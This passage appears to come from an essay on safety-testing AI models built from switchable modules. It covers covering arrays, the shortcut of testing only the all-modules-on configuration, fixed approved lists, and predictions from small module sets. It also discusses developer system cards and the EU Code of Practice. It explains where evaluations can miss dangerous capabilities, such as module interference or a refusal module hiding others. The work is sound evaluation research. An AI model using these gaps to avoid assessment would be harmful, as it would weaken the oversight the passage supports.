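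Covering arrays grow more slowly. If every module has ten settings, two-way coverage requires at least 100 tests, because any pair of modules has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of settings. Kuhn and colleagues describe a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests for an example with ten values per parameter. They estimate that four-way coverage of twenty such parameters would take about 20,000 tests.

Prompt formats also multiply the number of tests, because the format can change the measured interaction. Testing 211 configurations in three formats takes 633 tests. The evaluator can instead treat the format as one more factor in a covering array, which usually adds few tests. Two-way coverage then includes every module in every format, but not every pair of modules in every format. Reliably finding a failure that occurs only when two modules are combined in a particular format requires three-way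 coverage.

Replacing a module makes the results of every test that included it out of date, and replacing the base model makes all the results out of date. If a developer replaces one of twenty modules, 20 of the 211 tests include the old version, one with that module alone and 19 with a partner. A developer who updates every module once a month, one at a time, has to run 400 new tests a month to keep these results current. In the eight-test array, each module is on in four tests, so each update requires repeating those four.

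### Testing only the configuration with everything on

The quickest shortcut is to test the model once, with every module on. If switching on a module never lowers a dangerous capability, that result is an upper limit for every other configuration, so a model that is safe with every module on is also safe with fewer.

Interference breaks this rule. An evaluator who tested only the full merge in *Merge to Learn* would underestimate the model's science ability by 8.2 points. Vanagas and colleagues found that restricting a matrix sometimes raised accuracy, which is further evidence against relying on the rule without checking it.

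The shortcut is even less suitable if one of the modules makes the model refuse harmful requests, because the most dangerous configuration may then have every module on except that one. Testing the full set with and without that module helps, but these two tests can't show whether one capability module hides another's effect. An evaluator who relies on this shortcut should at least test the full set and then remove each module in turn, which takes 21 tests for twenty modules. If any removal raises the dangerous score, the full set's score is not an upper limit. Even if no single removal raises it, removing two modules at once may.

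### Approving a fixed list

Developers can avoid relying on predictions by allowing only configurations that evaluators have tested. If a company offers twelve configurations of a twenty-module model, evaluators can test those twelve without assuming anything about the other million or so. This is the strongest of the shortcuts when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can reject requests for any other configuration.

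A fixed list has three weaknesses:

- Anyone who obtains the weights and modules can assemble a configuration that is not on the list. The list therefore offers little protection for openly published models.
- Users with different configurations can pool their answers, so the evaluator has to test combinations of approved models as well.
- Every new customer need and every update requires new tests, so developers may be tempted to approve a configuration because it resembles one on the list. That brings back the predictions the list was meant to avoid.

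A developer can make a short list more useful by adding configurations that test the assumptions. Eight tests that provide two-way coverage take little effort compared with testing the approved twelve, and a failure in any of them would be a warning about future additions.

### Predicting large sets from small ones

Many developers will want to test modules alone and in pairs, then approve larger sets from those results. This is reasonable when the sets contain only a few modules, the evaluator has measured the margins, and a wrong prediction would do little harm. It becomes unreliable as sets grow, as it did in Zhu's merges of four and six modules, because random errors and neglected interactions accumulate.

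An evaluator can check the method on larger configurations that weren't used to fit it. With twenty modules, for example, the evaluator could fit the single and pair effects on 300 configurations, predict the results for another 50, and then test those 50. If the errors are small, the predictions are probably good for similar configurations. But if all 50 had ten modules on, the check provides little evidence about a configuration with eighteen on. As with restrictions, the evaluator has to choose the method before looking at the results.

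Checking predictions against 50 random configurations gives an estimate of the typical error but can miss rare large errors. If none of the 50 has a large error, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of all configurations have one.

### What developers test now

Frontier developers don't publish tests of models with many switchable modules, but they already release several versions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls "two configurations" of one model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next pair, identifies Fable's added classifiers as the difference between the two.

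Anthropic also tests its models under different conditions. For Claude Opus 5, it compared how the model handled harmful requests in the chat product and through the API without a system prompt. The safety instructions in the chat product's system prompt improved the results. Anthropic also tested whether a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, could run online influence campaigns. That version fell well short of being able to run one by itself, and the fully trained model refused. Anthropic again tested the chat product and a helpful-only version in its later report on Mythos 5.1.

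Testing the version with the fewest safeguards is a form of the shortcut of testing with everything on. It gives an upper limit on capability if safeguards only block abilities. That assumption is plausible for a classifier outside the model that blocks some answers. It is less certain when a developer removes safeguards by changing the weights, since the change may damage other skills. The test also doesn't measure interactions between capability modules, because these versions differ in their safeguards, not in which skills developers have added.

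The most detailed public rules on which versions to assess are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's relevant rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

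Under the code, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In assessments of large-scale risks, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. Developers must also describe how the versions they offer differ in safeguards and risks, and report how test scores compare across them. For monitoring after release, developers must generally give outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards.

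These rules are easier to apply to a few products than to a million configurations. The definition sets no minimum number of versions to test. With removable modules, it may be unclear which version is the most capable. If modules interfere, the configuration most capable in virology may have only some of them turned on, and finding it can take many of the tests that the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

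The code also requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities as well as a likely attacker could, and to match the tools and surrounding software that users are expected to have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement. The methods it considers include extra computing time for each answer, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Each method is another factor that can interact with the modules, and a covering array can include it as it does prompt formats.

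Companies that sign the code must state in their safety frameworks when they will run lighter tests during a model's life, for example after a certain time or when more users gain access. If a deliberate change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, they must complete a new full assessment before offering the changed model. Adding a module that contains dangerous knowledge would probably require one. Whether a new combination of old modules would is harder to judge, because the developer may need to test the combination to find out whether its capabilities have changed.

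One provision could reduce the work of testing many configurations. If a developer can show that a version is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has passed a full assessment, some of its duties become lighter. The version must score no higher than the assessed one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The two versions must also have no known design difference that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. Each qualifying configuration then needs only a lighter assessment, but the developer still has to run the benchmarks on every configuration it wants to approve. Benchmarks that cover each subject separately could also miss a skill that appears only when a task needs two modules.
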